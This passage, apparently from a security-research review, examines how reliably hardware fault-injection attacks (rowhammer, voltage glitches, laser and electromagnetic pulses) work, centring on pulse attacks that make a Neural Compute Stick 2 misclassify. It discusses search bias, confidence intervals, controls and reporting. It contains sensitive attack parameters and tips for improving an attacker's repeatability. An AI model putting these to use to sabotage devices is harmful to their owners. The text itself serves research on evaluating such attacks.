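Some of the flips also had little margin. Three of the eight bits needed 12,000 to 13,000 accesses, but the other five needed 15,000 to 16,000, close to the 16,400 that the 24-row pattern could deliver. For those five, slowing the hammering by 2% to 9% would be enough to prevent the flip.

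An attacker can reuse a map of vulnerable cells only while the same addresses refer to the same cells. On the card that Lin and colleagues tested, a program that reserved nearly all the memory got the same arrangement on every run. They suggest that the driver could randomise the arrangement, which would force the attacker to make a new map each time. A map of one card is also unlikely to fit another, since which cells are vulnerable depends on small differences in manufacturing.

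### Why the best result of a search looks too good

Someone attacking with pulses or glitches usually has to search for working settings, and the results of the search overstate how well the best settings work. Suppose a team tries 1,000 settings with 10 pulses each, and every setting has a true success rate of 5%. The chance of k successes at one setting is

```
(number of ways to choose k pulses out of 10) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k)
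```

Multiplying by 1,000 gives the expected number of settings with each result:

| Successes in 10 pulses | Apparent success rate | Expected number of settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 599 |
| 1 | 10% | 315 |
| 2 | 20% | 75 |
| 3 | 30% | 10 |
| 4 or more | 40% or more | 1 |

Suppose a team tests 1,000 fault settings with 10 pulses each, and every setting has a 5% chance of causing a misclassification on each pulse. About one setting will appear to work at least 40% of the time by chance. The team can't use the original 10 pulses to check whether that setting is better than the others, because it chose the setting based on those results. If it tests the same setting with 100 new pulses, it should expect about five successes.

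A search can still overstate success rates when some settings really are better. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 settings have a true success rate of 40% and the rest have a rate of 5%. On average, about six of the good settings and one of the poor ones will reach four successes in 10 attempts, so most of the candidates are good settings. But the good settings that pass will average about five successes, which suggests a rate of 50% rather than 40%, because the unlucky ones fell short of four.

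### How parameter-search studies retest their candidates

In *Fast Calibration of Fault Injection Equipment with Hyperparameter Optimization Techniques*, Werner, Maingault and Potet compared search methods for voltage glitches on three microcontrollers. They ran a small test program on each chip and counted a glitch as successful if the program returned a wrong result. They counted crashes and timeouts as attempts but not as successes.

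The team's random search tried 10,000 settings five times each. Five attempts can produce only six success rates (0%, 20%, 40% and so on), so many settings may tie for first place. After every 5,000 glitches, the team therefore fired another 1,000 with the best settings found so far to estimate their success rates. On one chip, the best settings from the random search succeeded 24% of the time. If all 1,000 glitches used a single setting, the 95% Wilson interval would be about 21% to 27%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

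Another method, successive halving, makes retesting part of the search. It starts with many settings, drops the worse half after each round and doubles the number of attempts for the rest:

```
round 1:    4,096 settings ×     1 glitch
round 2:    2,048 settings ×     2 glitches
round 3:    1,024 settings ×     4 glitches
...
round 12:       2 settings × 2,048 glitches
```

Each round takes 4,096 glitches. A poor setting that was lucky in the first round will almost certainly drop out later, because the tests get longer. But a good setting can drop out after one unlucky attempt, and Werner and colleagues found that the early rounds wasted many glitches on poor settings. On the chip where random search reached 24%, successive halving found a setting that worked 81% of the time.

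These rates apply to the test program. When Werner and colleagues attacked the read protection of a microcontroller, they still had to search for the right moment to glitch. Settings that succeeded 79% of the time on the test program broke the protection in under five minutes on average, while settings that succeeded 37% of the time did not break it at all. The test program helped identify which settings would work, but it did not measure how often the attack would succeed. The same would apply to a classifier, so the final retest has to count wrong labels.

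**Counting settings instead of shots.** A manufacturer checking a chip for weaknesses has a different aim from an attacker looking for one reliable setting. Krček and Ordas, in *Diversity Algorithms for Laser Fault Injection*, fired five laser shots at each setting and counted the setting as vulnerable if even one shot caused a fault. For a setting with a true success rate p, the chance of being counted is

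```
1 − (1 − p)^5 = 23% for p = 5%,   67% for p = 20%,   97% for p = 50%
```

The rule makes sense for a manufacturer, who wants to know about every weakness, including unreliable ones. But it gives little information about repeatability, and Krček and Ordas note that an attacker might prefer settings with consistent outcomes.

Their results also show that the percentages depend heavily on the search method. They ran each method five times on the same chip, with 6,000 settings per run. With random search, 0.61% of the tested settings were vulnerable. With a memetic algorithm, which combines and refines the best settings found so far, 33.84% were vulnerable, because the algorithm concentrated its shots on a sensitive region. The share of vulnerable settings in a search therefore can't serve as a chip's fault rate.

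Kučerák and colleagues calculated fault rates on the Neural Compute Stick 2 only from new trials run after the search, so lucky results in the search could not inflate the rates.

Two settings met the team's criteria for these trials, and the main results come from only one of them.

### Ten collapses on each of two days

Fresh trials from a single day can't show whether the rate is stable. Early in the project, Kučerák and colleagues had noticed that results varied from day to day, so they ran 64 trials with ResNet-50 on each of two days and compared the outcomes:

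| Outcome | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53 | 52 |
| Minor change | 0 | 1 |
| Major persistent loss | 10 | 10 |
| Device failure | 1 | 1 |

The researchers conclude that the earlier variation was limited to settings at the edge of the region where faults occur. However, 64 trials are too few to show that the rate is stable, despite the close match between the two days. Ten collapses in 64 trials is a rate of 15.6%, with a Wilson interval of about 9% to 26%, so the true rate could have been 10% on one day and 22% on the other.

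Some of the agreement must be luck, because even if the true rate were exactly 15.6% on both days, two series of 64 trials would produce the same number of collapses only about one time in ten. The two counts would typically differ by about three.

The check could also have missed a substantial change. If the rate had risen from 12% to 24% between the two days, a standard significance test at the 5% level would have missed it more than half the time. The results rule out only a drift of more than about 13 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing this to 5 points would take about 400 trials a day. At 512 images per trial, those would take a little over two hours of classification at the speed Tobiasz and colleagues measured on this type of stick.

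More trials on the same two days would still show only one day-to-day change. The team would need to spread the trials over more days to learn how much the rate usually varies.

The check's settings also limit how much it can show about the main results. It used a coil wound in the opposite direction, a different position and 300 volts instead of 348. Kučerák and colleagues describe the chosen point as being well inside the region where faults occur, but their map, made with the other coil, shows misclassifications mostly above about 350 volts. The two coils may have different thresholds, which would explain the discrepancy. Device failures were also rare in the check, at 1 in 64, but made up 19% of the main trials with ResNet-50 during classification, so the check provides very little evidence about whether that 19% is stable.

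### What else could change the result

Kučerák and colleagues consider the imprecise timing of the pulse the most serious threat to their results. They kept the intended delay constant and relied on 256 trials to average out the variation.

This approach works if the delays vary in the same way each time. Another team with a faster computer could get a different mix of delays, and therefore of outcomes. Device failures are probably the most sensitive to timing, since with VGG-11 they were much rarer when the pulse came before classification. Collapses caused by damage to stored data should depend less on timing. The original team plans to use a trigger signal from a modified version of Intel's software.

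The team cooled the stick with a fan. They did not record the room temperature, though doing so would have taken almost no effort, so nobody can check whether fault rates differed on warmer days.

Near the edge of the sensitive region, small changes in coil height or voltage altered the outcome. Some heights in the team's data repository use an older scale that differs from the published one by 0.45 millimetres. Most successful pulses needed a gap of less than about half a millimetre, so someone repeating the experiment without correcting for this difference could miss the effect entirely.

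A few collapses might have happened without any pulse, for example because of a fault in the USB connection. Kučerák and colleagues measured normal accuracy at the start of each day but did not run an equally long series of trials with the pulse generator switched off. If 256 such trials had produced no collapse, the Wilson interval for the rate of spontaneous collapses would have been entirely below 1.5%.

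Their data already include something close to this control. Of the 2,750 pulses at random points above the idle stick, only three caused clear collapses. Spontaneous collapses should have appeared in these trials too, so their rate is unlikely to be much above 0.3% if conditions were similar. That is far too low to explain the collapses in the main trials.

The random pulses are less useful for judging device failures, because a pulse might disturb the USB cable or the host computer instead of the chip. Kučerák and colleagues plan to fire the coil well away from the chip as a control, which would help separate these causes.

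**One device.** All the 2026 results come from a single stick. A vulnerability in one randomly chosen device is weak evidence about how common it is. If all n tested devices are vulnerable, the lower end of the Wilson interval for the share of vulnerable devices is

```
n / (n + 3.84) = 21% for one device,   57% for five,   72% for ten
```

Earlier experiments by other teams also found that this product can misclassify after a physical disturbance. Bhasin and colleagues caused wrong labels on the same type of stick with a different setup, and the NASA team saw persistent misclassification under radiation. Nobody has reproduced the collapse rates, the position of the sensitive regions or the ranking of the three models.

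Laser experiments suggest that settings only partly transfer from one chip to another. In *The More You Know*, Krček, Ordas and colleagues (2022) point out that a change of chip or equipment can shift the best settings, so the search has to start again. To shorten it, they trained a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, on the results from one chip and used the rules to choose starting points for a search on other samples of the same chip. This search performed up to 60% better than a memetic algorithm with random starting points. The first chip's results evidently helped on the others, but an attacker would still need to search on each new device.

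### Focus, dirt and grid spacing in laser tests

A laser can hit a much smaller target than a coil, so its results are more sensitive to small changes in the setup. Reghenzani, Baroffio and colleagues (2024), in *Laser Fault Injection Methodology for Software Reliability Testing*, describe the practical obstacles they met at Politecnico di Milano. They fired a laser at a microcontroller's memory and counted flipped bits, but did not test a classifier.

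Focus was the largest problem the team measured. Moving the laser 5 micrometres out of focus in either direction reduced the number of flipped bits by 30% to 40%. The focus drifted by roughly 5 to 10 micrometres a day as the temperature changed, so they realigned the laser every 12 hours. The drift varied from day to day, so a fixed correction would not have worked.

Drift on this scale could make two equally robust classifiers appear to differ. If a team tested one network in the morning and another in the evening, the second might appear a third more robust only because the laser had moved out of focus. Alternating between the networks would spread the drift over both.

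Dirt had a smaller effect. In a region with an almost transparent spot of dirt on one half, the laser flipped 492 bits in the dirty half and 606 in the clean half. Reghenzani and colleagues report a 23% reduction, but relative to the clean half it is 19%.

The spacing of the shots can also bias a result. In the memory, bands where the laser flipped bits alternated with bands where it had no effect, each about 2 micrometres wide. A scan whose steps matched this pattern could hit mostly sensitive bands or mostly insensitive ones. Very fine steps avoid the problem but take too long. Scanning the whole chip, about 5 by 4 millimetres, in steps of 0.1 micrometres would take 2 billion shots. At 10 milliseconds per shot, that is about 230 days, twice the 115 days given in the paper. The team recommends moving the laser continuously or at random for large areas and keeping grids for small ones.

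They also chose the laser's energy with repeatability in mind. Below 75 picojoules nothing happened, and above 500 the laser triggered short circuits that can destroy the chip. Between 200 and 300 picojoules the average number of flipped bits hardly changed, so they worked in the upper part of this range, where a small error in the energy would make little difference. Attackers and testers using coils could likewise choose a voltage and height at which small changes do not affect the success rate, even if another setting succeeds slightly more often.

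Even in this range, the number of flipped bits varied widely from shot to shot. The average was stable at about two, but few shots flipped exactly two. An attack that needs one particular bit to flip, and no others, would be much less repeatable than the average suggests.

Preparing the chip adds variation between devices. The team removed part of the package to reach the silicon and polished the surface. Removing the package from one side can bend the chip by 10 to 30 micrometres, several times the focus error that reduced the number of flipped bits by a third. They recommend measuring the thickness of the remaining silicon so that others can reproduce the experiment. An electromagnetic pulse usually needs no such preparation, so it avoids this source of variation.

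### What to report

Readers can judge an attack's repeatability only if they know how the team determined its success rate. The table lists the information readers need and compares it with what Kučerák and colleagues published for the Neural Compute Stick 2.

| Item | What to report | Kučerák and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Every pulse at the final settings, including those that crashed the device | 1,536, in six groups of 256 |
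| Outcomes | Separate counts for unchanged results, wrong labels and device failures, plus the wrong labels themselves | Counts for four outcomes; a summary of the labels for 22 collapses |
| Settings tried | The size of the search and the rule for choosing the final settings | About 16,000 trials; frequent accuracy changes and few device failures |
| Retests | The number of fresh attempts after choosing the settings | All 1,536 |
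| Days | Separate results for each day | Two days with 64 trials each, at different settings from the main trials |
| Devices | The number of devices, with separate results for each | One |
| Controls | An equally long series without pulses, and one with the coil away from the chip | Accuracy without pulses at the start of each day; neither of the two series |
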